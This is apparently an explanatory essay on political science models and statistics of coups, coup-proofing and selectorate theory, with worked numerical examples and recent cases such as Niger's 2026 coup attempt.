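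The ruler also has three ways to make the general loyal when the threat is only 1. He can cut the general's resources from 2 to 1.3, though the army's chance of defeating the threat then falls from 67 to 57 percent. He can use coup-proofing to raise the cost of a coup from 0.1 to 0.2. Or he can appoint somebody who is better off under the regime, with b at 0.55 instead of 0.4. McMahon and Slantchev assume the ruler gives up nothing by using this last method, because his government already favours some groups over others. They mention Burundi, where most of the 17 officers on the National Revolutionary Council came from the ruling Tutsi minority and only three from the Hutu majority.

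A ruler who knows the size of the threat therefore never suffers a coup in this model. He knows exactly how much he can safely give the general and never gives more, so he sometimes sends a weaker army against the enemy than he would like. The guardianship dilemma still raises his risk of defeat.

### When the general knows more than the ruler

Coups become possible again in the model if only the general knows how large the threat is, which is plausible because armies specialize in judging enemies. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev use a general with θ = 16, b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, and a threat that is either 1 or 4. Putting these values into their formulas gives the ruler two sensible options. He can give the general 0.137 units of resources, the most the general can have and still stay loyal if the threat is small, or close to 0.25, which is best against the large threat.

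| Resources given to the general | Ruler's chance of survival if the threat is small | Ruler's chance of survival if the threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 69% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 50% |

The 4 percent results from a coup. A general who is armed for a large threat but faces a small one prefers to take over, and he succeeds four times in five. If he fails, the ruler has to face the threat without him, and usually loses. So overestimating the threat is much more dangerous than underestimating it, and with these numbers the ruler should arm the general for a large threat only if he is about 96 percent sure it is large.

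McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, not the threat alone, causes disloyalty. In their account, coups should be most likely during long periods of peace, when generals and politicians have nothing to settle their disagreements about the threat, and least likely during long wars, when everybody can see how strong the enemy is.

This model connects the danger from enforcers with the ruler's ignorance of what his subjects think. The threat can be a revolt, and a ruler who has frightened his subjects into silence has to ask his army and police how serious the danger is. They know more than he does and have a reason to exaggerate if they want a bigger budget. If he believes them, he arms them more heavily than he should, and the model predicts a coup when the danger turns out to be small.

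The result that a known threat leads to no coup assumes that the ruler can freely set the army's resources before the general acts. Many rulers inherit an army, and trying to cut its budget could provoke the coup they are trying to avoid. The game also ends once somebody has faced the threat. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that a general who has just won a war still has the army the ruler gave him to win it, and that the ruler might prefer the war to continue.

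### Armies that bargain

The general in that model either rebels or obeys, but soldiers in Svolik's model can also bargain, and a coup happens when bargaining fails. In return for putting down mass opposition, they want more autonomy and more say over policy. They threaten to intervene if the ruler breaks the agreement, but they can't always see whether he is keeping it.

The bargaining depends on how large a threat the population poses. Where that threat is small, the ruler can manage with the police and keep the army too weak to demand much. Where it is very large, he has to build an army so strong that he gives it what it wants, so it has little need to intervene openly. In between, the army is strong enough to threaten to intervene, but not so strong that the ruler always yields. Each side takes risks to get as much as it can, and sometimes the army carries out its threat. Svolik tested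 this with statistics on military involvement in dictatorships and found, as the model predicts, that intervention is most likely when the mass threat is intermediate.

The test supports the model, but any such test needs an indirect measure of how dangerous a population would be if a ruler stopped repressing it, because nobody can observe that directly. Economic inequality is a natural choice, since people with more to gain have more reason to revolt. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, inequality also changes what soldiers would earn in a democracy and what they could take by ruling. A correlation between inequality and military intervention might therefore come from either the threat of revolt or the soldiers' own incentives.

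McMahon and Slantchev object to Svolik's explanation of why bargaining breaks down. They write that soldiers may not see everything a government does, but can see the big things, such as the military budget, and usually help decide them. They find it more plausible that the army keeps secrets from the ruler than the reverse.

Both models predict few coups when the threat is very large. In Svolik's, this is because the soldiers already have most of what they want, while in McMahon and Slantchev's, the general doesn't want to take power and have to face the threat himself. Counting coups therefore can't show which explanation is right, but looking at what armies receive might help. If Svolik is right, armies in the most threatened dictatorships should have won large privileges and control over their own affairs. McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that these armies should be well armed but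 need not have won any concessions.

### Armies that stand aside

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that theorists have focused too much on coups and too little on defection. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers may expect to keep their jobs under the next government. They then have little reason to save the ruler, even if they don't want to replace him. Paine thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies.

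McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves out this possibility, because a general whose side loses to the threat always gets 0. To add it to their example, suppose that the general with m = 2 can also stand aside and let the opposition win, and that the new government would leave him with a position worth 0.2. When T is 4, loyalty is worth only 0.13 to him, so he stands aside. When T is 1, he still prefers a coup, worth 0.34. He switches from a coup to standing aside when T is about 2.4, and he doesn't defend the ruler at any size of threat.

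If the new government would leave him with only 0.1, he is loyal when T is between 3.33 and 6, rebels when T is lower, and stands aside when T is higher. If he expects nothing from the opposition, the original result holds, and every threat above 3.33 keeps him loyal.

Paine similarly concludes that a competent army is loyal only if the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including soldiers. Rulers therefore have fewer occasions to prefer a competent army than earlier theories suggested.

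The argument may also help explain a finding by Michael Desch, that civilians control their armies best when foreign threats are grave and worst when the threat is domestic. McMahon and Slantchev say it isn't clear why the two should differ so much. Officers may expect a foreign conqueror to dismiss or imprison them, but domestic protesters might need an army as soon as they take office. Romania's generals in 1989, for example, could reasonably have expected to keep their posts.

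A ruler who expects a larger threat to keep his soldiers in line may find that it stops them from seizing power but also makes them more willing to let him fall. A moderate opposition that promises to leave the army alone could be more dangerous to him than a violent one that promises to put the officers on trial.

### Influence and corruption

Secret police can serve themselves in less visible ways than a coup. In *Preventive Repression*, Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski (2019) modelled the agencies whose routine work is to prevent opponents from organizing. They distinguish two kinds of moral hazard. In the first, which they call politics, agents use their position to influence the government and take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power. In the second, corruption, agents enrich themselves in ways that don't directly reduce the ruler's share, such as taking bribes from businesses.

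Dragu and Przeworski found that the ruler and his agents are both better off when the agents can engage only in politics than when they can choose between politics and corruption, even though someone else pays for corruption. One possible explanation is that an agent who lives on a share of the ruler's income loses it if the ruler falls, so he has a strong reason to do his job well. An agent with income from corruption depends less on the ruler, who then has less to offer him in return for hard work.

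A ruler who lets his police take bribes so that he can pay them lower wages may therefore get less protection, a loss that his accounts don't show. This result comes from a model in which politics and corruption are separate. In practice, a police chief who has grown rich on bribes can also use the money to gain influence.

### Loyal or competent aides

A ruler can also try to avoid paying for loyalty by choosing people who are less able to betray him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) made this argument in *Dictators and their Viziers*, which Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A ruler hires an aide, the vizier, to protect him against an enemy. The vizier's competence is his ability to judge how strong the enemy is. A vizier who judges this well also knows better when betraying the ruler would be profitable, so the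 ruler has to pay him more to keep him loyal. A less competent vizier is cheaper and safer. The ruler doesn't choose a completely incompetent one, because a vizier who can't tell a weak enemy from a strong one wastes money defending against dangers that don't exist.

According to Egorov and Sonin, weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to choose mediocre aides. Rewards are of limited use in preventing betrayal, since a ruler can pay them only if he survives, and an aide has the most reason to betray him when his survival is in doubt. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists calls their paper a toy model, useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

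McMahon and Slantchev disagree with the conclusion. In their model, competence is the ability to win fights, and a general's strength is his competence θ multiplied by his resources m. A general with θ = 2 and one unit of resources is as useful against the enemy, and as dangerous to the ruler, as a general with θ = 1 and two units. But the ruler has to pay for resources and not for competence, so he should always hire the most competent general and, if he is worried, give him a smaller army. They also question the assumption that an aide's competence has no effect on whether the ruler's enemies win, and they cite Saddam Hussein's treatment of his senior officers as evidence for their view.

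The two models may describe different jobs. A ruler can limit how many tanks a general gets, so he can reasonably choose a brilliant general and give him a small force. A chief of secret police is useful mainly for what he knows about the ruler's enemies, and the ruler can't limit that knowledge in the same way. The ruler wants him to know a great deal about everybody, but a chief who does can also tell which side is likely to win.

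Even for generals, McMahon and Slantchev's advice works only if the ruler can tell who is competent, as they assume he can, and can keep the army small. If he can't judge competence, he may choose a man he trusts, because trustworthiness is all he can judge. If he needs a big army for a war, or inherited one, he may prefer a commander who isn't clever enough to use it against him.

In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, an aide chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. Competence makes the aide better at his ordinary work. But competent people also tend to have better prospects elsewhere, so they lose less if the dictator falls and have less reason to be loyal. This is Paine's point about competent armies applied to individuals, and it gives the ruler a reason to prefer aides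 with poor prospects elsewhere.

Egorov and Sonin later extended their argument in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine? A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy*. In their model, repression, loyal subordinates and disastrous policies can reinforce one another over time, because after each mistake the ruler has more enemies and more reason to repress. The incompetence around him results from many decisions, each of which made him safer at the time.

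The theory is hard to test because observers usually judge a dictator's advisers incompetent after one of his policies has failed. A researcher would need to measure the advisers' ability when they were appointed and include dictators whose gambles succeeded.

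## Selectorate theory: how many supporters a ruler must pay

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler has to keep one vizier loyal, and in McMahon and Slantchev's, one general. Most rulers rely on a group, and the cost of keeping it loyal depends on its size and on how easily the ruler could replace its members.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory around these two facts and set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They describe every government, democratic or not, by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who could be among the ruler's backers. The winning coalition, W, is the smaller group whose support he must keep. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how many supporters a leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party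 members with enough standing to help choose or remove a leader, and the winning coalition a few powerful people among them.

A ruler who needs few backers has little reason to govern well. He can reward them with private goods, such as monopolies, bribes or access to scarce foreign currency, which go only to the people he chooses. He can also provide public goods, such as national defence or courts that protect property, which benefit everybody. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a ruler with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten backers, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs a hundred, they would get only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good.

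### Why a small coalition is loyal

In each round of their model, the ruler chooses his backers and makes them an offer. A challenger then makes a rival offer, and the selectorate chooses between the two. The ruler loses power only if he keeps fewer than W of his own backers and the challenger attracts at least W people.

The challenger can promise to spend the whole budget on the people who bring him to power, but they can't be sure he will keep them on afterwards. In the model, each member of the selectorate gets on slightly better with some politicians than with others, and nobody knows who will get on with the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people he gets on with best, whether or not they helped him. A defector's chance of being in the new coalition is W/S.

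The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified case with private goods only. The ruler has a budget of 100 every year and pays each backer v. A backer thinks a payment next year is worth half as much as the same payment now, which economists call a discount factor of 0.5. Getting v every year is then worth v + v/2 + v/4 and so on, or 2v. If he defects, he gets 100/W once, which is his share of the whole budget. After that, the new ruler pays the same rate v to his own coalition, and v every year starting next year is worth v today. The defector has only a W/S chance of getting it, so he stays loyal if

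2v ≥ 100/W + (W/S)v.

With ten backers from a selectorate of a hundred, the condition becomes 2v ≥ 10 + 0.1v, so the ruler must pay each backer at least about 5.26.

| Backers needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Pay for each backer | Total bill | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.26 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.33 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.67 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.03 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

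Autocrats do overpay each supporter, as with any efficiency wage, and each of the ten backers in the top row gets about four times as much as each of the fifty in the next row. But the ten cost less in total than the fifty, and the ruler keeps each of them loyal for about half of the 10 that a rival would offer.

The total bill in this case is 100 / (2 − W/S), so it depends only on the ratio of W to S. Ten backers out of twenty cost as much as fifty out of a hundred. The ruler pays less when there are many potential replacements for each backer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the ideal arrangement for a ruler is universal suffrage with rigged elections, because almost anyone could in principle join the coalition but few people do, which makes backers easy to replace. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, by contrast, a dictator holds elections to convince the opposition that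 he is popular.

The ruler in this example must pay supporters at least 50 in total, however large the selectorate. This holds even if the ruler needs only one backer, because a rival could offer that person the whole 100. Only a ruler who needed no human backers could avoid paying.

The ruler also saves more when his backers care more about the future. If their discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ruler in the top row keeps 89, because the prospect of many more years of pay outweighs the challenger's single large payment. But if the backers learn that he will die within the year, they will soon face a new ruler whether or not they stay loyal. He can then offer them only this year's payment, and needs the whole 100 to match his rival.

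This kind of loyalty comes from fear of what a successor would do. Backers who expect their present ruler to drop them have much less reason to stay, as Roessler's research on African coups suggests. The ruler in the model avoids this problem because everyone knows from the start who gets on with him, so he can choose his natural supporters and keep them. Wintrobe's dictator can't be sure who his natural supporters are, so he might have to pay all his backers more than the formula suggests, or recruit more than he needs. In many coups, a rival can win by breaking up the ruler's coalition without assembling his own, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspected that a ruler facing this threat would also recruit extra backers.

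### What the backers want

The ruler always prefers a small coalition and a large selectorate. His backers prefer a small selectorate, because it makes them harder to replace, but their views on the size of the coalition are more complicated.

The $1,000 example can show why if we also assume a selectorate of 1,000, the same discount factor of 0.5, and a public good whose value rises in proportion to the money spent on it. The ruler pays each backer about $50 if he has ten and about $13 if he has forty. With sixty, public goods become the cheaper way to please them. But everybody enjoys public goods whoever is in power, so a backer who defects doesn't risk losing them, and the ruler has to spend the whole $1,000 to match his rival. Each backer then gets $20 worth. Members of the coalition of forty would therefore be better off if it grew to sixty, or if it shrank to ten and they were among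 the ten.

In the full model, rulers provide a mixture of goods and the change is more gradual, but the backers' benefits still fall and then rise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain why a king and his court might at first agree to keep the court small. If the court grows beyond a certain size, its members want it to grow further, but the king doesn't.

A ruler can also change the size of his coalition to deal with a threat. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that a ruler who expects a revolt should bring more people into his coalition, and one who expects a coup should purge it. They estimated each leader's risk of revolt and of a coup from his health, his experience, the economy and the country's institutions. These estimates predicted later changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts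 and coups did. When both risks were high, institutions became volatile but didn't change in a consistent direction, which is what we would expect if rulers had to guess which threat was worse. However, the estimated risks may differ from what the leaders actually feared.

### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and also owned the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as close to a natural experiment, since the same man governed both places at the same time under different rules. In Belgium, Leopold had a constitution, a parliament and an electorate of 137,000 in a population of nearly six million, a broad franchise for its day. In the Congo he answered to no parliament and depended on hired men.

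In Belgium, Leopold supported a large programme of road and railway building in 1886 to reduce unemployment, and a law in 1889 that banned the employment of children under twelve. In the Congo, his armed police, the Force Publique, made people collect rubber and beat, maimed or killed those who missed their quotas. Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates that the regime may have killed as many as ten million people. Leopold built roads in the Congo only where they helped to move rubber.

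Racism is another possible explanation. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita compared Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965 and later renamed it Zaire. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, but he too relied on a small coalition, stole on a huge scale and left his country poorer than the average African country, with more torture. The comparison shows that a ruler could plunder the Congo without being a foreign racist, but not that racism made no difference to how Leopold treated the Congolese. Both rulers also had valuable natural resources to sell, which may have tempted them to plunder whatever the size of their coalitions.

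Leopold's winning coalition in the Congo is also unclear. The police received low salaries and made most of their money from commissions on what they delivered. A Danish missionary reported that a soldier told him, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber," and said the commissioner had promised to shorten their service if they brought in plenty of hands, which the police cut off as proof of killings. Soldiers who killed to leave their jobs sooner don't fit the theory, in which supporters back a ruler because they fear losing their privileges. The officers and overseers who grew rich fit it better, but they didn't end Leopold's rule either. World opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to give the Congo up. Bueno de Mesquita points out that this happened only after his terminal illness became known, when his cronies could no longer count on him for rewards. That explanation works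 better for Mobutu, whose army lost its reason to defend him once it knew he was dying.

### The dispute over the statistics

The four theorists tested their predictions on many countries, using data from Polity, a project that scores political institutions. Their measure of W had only five values and their measure of S only three, and they admitted that both were crude. Larger coalitions went with higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties and better public health, and smaller ones with more corruption. Autocrats stayed in office about twice as long as democrats on average, though they were more likely than democrats to lose office in their first couple of years and less likely to afterward. The theorists attribute this pattern to the time an autocrat's backers need to learn whether he will keep them.

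Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and the correlation between coalition size (W) and a standard democracy score was 0.8. The theorists wanted to show that W mattered even after accounting for democracy. They predicted each country's democracy score from W and selectorate size (S), then controlled only for the part of the score that this prediction missed. This method attributes to W any effect it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, proved that the resulting estimate for W has the same bias as if the theorists had left democracy out.

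This made a large difference to the result for national savings. The book reported that savings rose by 12.64 points for each unit of W, but the theorists had treated income in the same way as democracy. Countries with large coalitions tend to be rich, and rich countries save more, so the method attributed to W about 23 points that were the effect of income. It also subtracted about 8 points that were the effect of democracy, which went with lower savings. Correcting for both brought the estimate down to −2.58, which was no longer statistically significant.

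Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone recalculated, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book claimed that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, more than four times the difference Clarke and Stone found.

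One of the reversals concerns the claim that a ruler with a small coalition pays his backers less in total. The theorists tested this by checking whether governments with larger coalitions spent a larger share of national income. In the original results these governments spent a larger share, but in the corrected results they spent a smaller one. Government spending is a rough measure of what a ruler pays his backers, since it includes schools and roads as well as bribes, but the theorists chose this test themselves.

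In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without that method. The new tests controlled for the elements of democracy that W does not include. W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

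The two sides controlled for different things. If a large winning coalition is much of what makes a country democratic, then holding the country's whole democracy score constant removes part of the effect of W, the coalition's size. But Clarke and Stone were testing the theorists' own claim that W still mattered with democracy held constant. The new tests support a narrower claim, that W predicts what governments provide better than the rest of democracy does.

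### Small coalitions that governed well

Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, objected to the theory itself. Taiwan after 1949, South Korea after 1961, China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 all had small coalitions and sustained fast economic growth, while North Korea and Mao's China, also with small coalitions, did far worse. China's and Vietnam's policies changed dramatically when they turned to markets, but the theorists' measures of W and S show no change that would explain it. Hanson and Gallagher think the coalition's members and their preferences changed, which the theory can't account for because it assumes that all backers want the same things.

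The theory allows for autocrats who govern well, since a ruler who keeps 47 out of 100 can spend it on schools if he likes. Bueno de Mesquita gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. Hanson and Gallagher argue that the East Asian successes were not oddities of this kind, because the rulers had political reasons to provide public goods. They wanted to prevent revolts by people outside the selectorate, whom the original theory treats as almost irrelevant to a ruler's survival.

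Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the theorists, later added the threat of revolution. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* argues that a ruler may respond by restricting freedoms that help people organize or by providing more public goods, depending partly on where his revenue comes from. Hanson and Gallagher reply that the model still treats political freedom as one of the public goods, so a ruler in it can't offer schools and clinics while banning opposition, though the East Asian governments did both.

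In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), a review of the theory's usefulness for studying dictatorships, Gallagher and Hanson doubted that anyone could identify the selectorate where there are no working rules for succession. They called the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule, and thought its poor measures of W and S cast doubt on its central findings about how long rulers survive. Some dictatorships would be easier to classify than others. A ruling party's central committee has a membership list, but there is no such list of a strongman's cronies, and he may not know which of them he could do without.

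### Better measures

Two of the theorists, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, have since made a new measure of coalition size from the data of V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate political systems. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) compares it with eight widely used measures of regime type to see which best accounts for 30 indicators of what governments provide. The new measure generally did better, including among non-democracies alone. The link between coalition size and what governments provide has therefore held up under a corrected method and a better measure, though the theorists themselves did the testing both times.

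A more direct measure of coalition size casts doubt on the idea that small coalitions are safer. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports on research that used expert ratings of which social groups supported each regime between 1789 and 2020. Regimes with larger support coalitions lasted longer, even in comparisons among autocracies, mainly because fewer of them fell to popular uprisings. A larger coalition did not significantly change the risk of a military coup. The paper lists greater vulnerability to coups among the dangers of narrow coalitions, but its figures on coalition size don't support that.

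These results don't directly contradict selectorate theory. The researchers counted every group whose withdrawal would make the regime substantially more likely to fall, and those groups can include far more people than the minimum a ruler needs. They also studied how long regimes last, and a regime can outlive several rulers. A dictator with a small coalition may be fairly safe from his own backers but more exposed to a revolt.

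Backers might also have less to fear from a change of ruler than the theory assumes. *Making Autocracy Work*, a paper from the London School of Economics, argues that an autocracy governs well when the selectorate can remove a bad leader without losing power itself. It reports that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones, and that after a leader's natural death, their selectorates seem to have managed to choose a successor and stay in power. In the simplified case, if ten backers were certain to keep their places under a successor, the ruler would have to pay them all 100 instead of 52.6.

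## Statistics on coups and on measures to prevent them

A dictator's backers often replace him and stay in power. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as a set of rules, often informal, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. When Islamists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, his regime fell too, and clerics set up a different autocracy. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes also brought a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

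Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a dictator is more likely to face punishment if his regime falls with him and another autocracy replaces it than if the regime survives or the country democratizes.

Svolik's finding that insiders caused 68 percent of dictators' falls covers only nonconstitutional exits. About two-thirds of dictators between 1946 and 2008 left that way, so insiders forced out a little under half of all dictators. Coups account for a much smaller share of exits among leaders of every kind, democrats included. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count in which coups make up nearly 9 percent of the changes of leader between 1919 and 2004. Rebels and mass uprisings account for about a quarter of the collapses of whole autocratic regimes.

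Military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, although they last longer if one man gathers power for himself, according to *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018).

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reported in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that, since the end of the Cold War, coups had removed a smaller share of dictators and popular revolts a larger share. They thought one likely reason was a change in what Western powers wanted from the countries they supported. They wrote after the Arab Spring but before the run of African coups that began in 2020.

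### Counting coups up to 2026

The most widely used list of coups comes from Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of government, and an attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, gives 245 successes up to 2024. If the older entries haven't changed much, about 18 coups succeeded from 2011 to 2024, or 1.3 a year, compared with 3.7 a year from 1950 to 2010.

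Recent coups are concentrated in Africa. By the end of 2022, 13 percent of African countries had suffered a coup in the previous two years, six times the share four years earlier. *Africa coups*, an AFP report in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, counted ten successful coups on the continent between August 2020 and December 2025. The latest was in Guinea-Bissau, and a group of soldiers had just failed to take power in Benin.

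Other lists give quite different totals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, recorded 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It covers more kinds of events than Powell and Thyne do, including conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

| Dataset | Years | What it counts | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | 1946–2008 | Dictators forced out by any regime insider | 205 | Not counted |
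| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites | 227 | 230 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | A wide array of events, in every country | 472 | 408, plus 281 conspiracies |

Lists of coups also change as researchers compare them. *Cline Center Coup D'état Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2020) describes successive versions of the Cline data, one of which added 67 events. The team found 47 of those by going through Colpus, a rival list presented in *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021). Colpus also records who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime.

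Successful coups are easier to count than failed ones, but the count still depends on how long the new ruler must hold power. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another list, requires a month, so it would count a junta that lasted two weeks as a failure, while Powell and Thyne would count it as a success. The Center is confident that its list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. Governments can invent a plot to justify arrests or hide a real one to avoid looking weak.

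A recent case shows how hard the coding can be. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace and the state television station in the capital, Niamey, then fell back to an air base and surrendered the next day. Every list of coups has to settle whether this was a mutiny or a coup attempt, the question in the title of the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026). Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it as a coup attempt on 29 August and promised to code the outcome within a week.

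### Why raw comparisons mislead

Rulers take precautions against coups because they are in danger, so comparing rulers who took a precaution with rulers who didn't may not show whether it prevents coups.

In an invented example, a hundred rulers have dangerous armies and a hundred have safe ones. Over some period, a dangerous army has a 20 percent chance of attempting a coup and a safe one has a 2 percent chance. High pay halves both figures. The rulers know which kind of army they have, so 80 of those with dangerous armies pay well, but only 20 of those with safe armies do. The hundred who pay well face about eight attempts (80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.01 = 8.2), and the hundred who don't face about six (20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.02 = 5.6). Someone who compared only these totals could conclude that high pay causes coup attempts, even though it halves the risk for both kinds of army.

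Researchers usually respond by controlling for visible signs of danger, such as past coups, poverty and type of regime. These controls help only to the extent that they capture what the ruler knows about his own officers, and he knows more than appears in any dataset. Better studies look for a difference between countries that the ruler didn't choose, but nobody has found one for several of the measures.

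### Rival armed forces

Counterbalancing means setting up armed units outside the regular army to check it. James Quinlivan's 1999 article on coup-proofing in the Middle East described how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia built parallel forces and filled sensitive posts with people from what he called communities of trust, such as the ruler's family or sect. His cases showed that rulers who did this could last a long time, but we can't tell from three long-lived regimes what would have happened without the parallel forces.

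In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin used data on state security forces in many countries, along with sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but doesn't reduce their number. In her 2020 book, which uses data on 110 countries over fifty years, she adds that counterbalancing can provoke new attempts because regular soldiers resent the favoured units.

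The finding that coup attempts against counterbalanced rulers fail more often is less exposed to the problem in the example, because it compares coup attempts only with other coup attempts. Some bias could remain. Soldiers who face a presidential guard should attempt a coup only when they think their chances are good, but that would make attempts against counterbalanced rulers look more successful, and De Bruin found the opposite. A ruler who can afford a strong guard may also be harder to overthrow for other reasons. The case studies help with that doubt because they show what the rival units did during the attempts.

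Counterbalancing could work in two ways. It may make coordination harder, because plotters have to bring more units into the secret. Or members of the rival force may fight because they would lose their privileges if the coup succeeded. De Bruin found that the second explanation matters more. The privileges that give the rival force a reason to fight therefore also make the rest of the army angry.

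The soldiers who attempted a coup in Niger in August 2026 came from Ouallam, Téra and Dosso, bases for the war against Islamist groups in the southwest, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026). The Presidential Guard repelled them at the palace and then, with Russian troops, forced them to surrender at the air base. The Guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while the regular units suffer most of the deaths, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026).

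The present ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, also came to power through the Guard. He had commanded it for twelve years when its members detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023 and Tchiani took his place. Counterbalancing may protect a ruler from the regular army but leave him exposed to the force that protects him.

De Bruin told Hamilton College, where she teaches, that counterbalancing the army with rival forces also increases the risk that a coup attempt will turn into a civil war, because a force with privileges to lose has reason to keep fighting. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. They helped remove him in 2019 and went to war with the army in 2023.

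### Pay and military budgets

In the models, rulers pay soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive. The statistical evidence that this works is less clear, for the reason given in the worked example. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that governments facing a high risk of a coup tend to spend more on their armies, and they compared the military in such countries to a protection racket. If they are right, the most expensive armies will often be the most dangerous to their governments.

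Gabriel Leon's *Loyalty for sale?* (2014) partly avoids the difficulty by comparing countries where a coup succeeded with countries where one failed. Luck has a good deal to do with whether an attempted coup succeeds, so the two groups should be fairly similar. Leon found that military spending rose more after successes than after failures. Fear alone wouldn't explain the gap, because a failed coup frightens a ruler too. More likely, soldiers who take power give themselves more money, which is what the models assume they want.

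Leon also found that coups were more likely where military spending was a smaller share of national income. Rulers who fear a coup may spend more on the military, but that would tend to make high spending go with more coups, so it probably biases the comparison against Leon's finding.

Military spending also affects whether coups succeed. Jonathan Powell, one of the compilers of the coup list, found in 2012 that better-funded militaries attempt fewer coups, but their attempts are more likely to succeed. A ruler who buys better weapons to win the army's loyalty gains some loyalty but also makes the army more dangerous.

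Budgets are also a poor measure of what soldiers receive. Most soldiers in Niger earn less than 170 dollars a month, while the country's median salary is roughly 132 dollars, so many of the men who attacked the palace may have been better paid than the typical worker. Janes reports that soldiers' pay often came late, that units mutinied over pay, food and ammunition in 2025, and that one unit refused to deploy in July 2026. Niger's security forces lost an average of 33 people a month after the 2023 coup, compared with nine a month over the three years before it. Pay that would keep soldiers loyal away from the fighting may not be enough when they expect to be killed.

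### Agreements with foreign armies

Acemoglu and colleagues' model of military dictatorship depends on soldiers not believing a government's promise to keep paying them. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (Rahman 2026) argues that a foreign government can make that promise more believable. Defence cooperation agreements are treaties between two countries on routine matters such as training, arms purchases and joint exercises, and they don't require either country to defend the other in war. Nearly a thousand are in force.

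The argument is that a government can't easily use a patrol vessel or a place at a foreign staff college for something else, so the army can count on receiving it, and that the army knows a coup would probably stop the supply. After the Egyptian coup of 2013, the United States froze hundreds of millions of dollars in military aid and halted deliveries of Apache helicopters.

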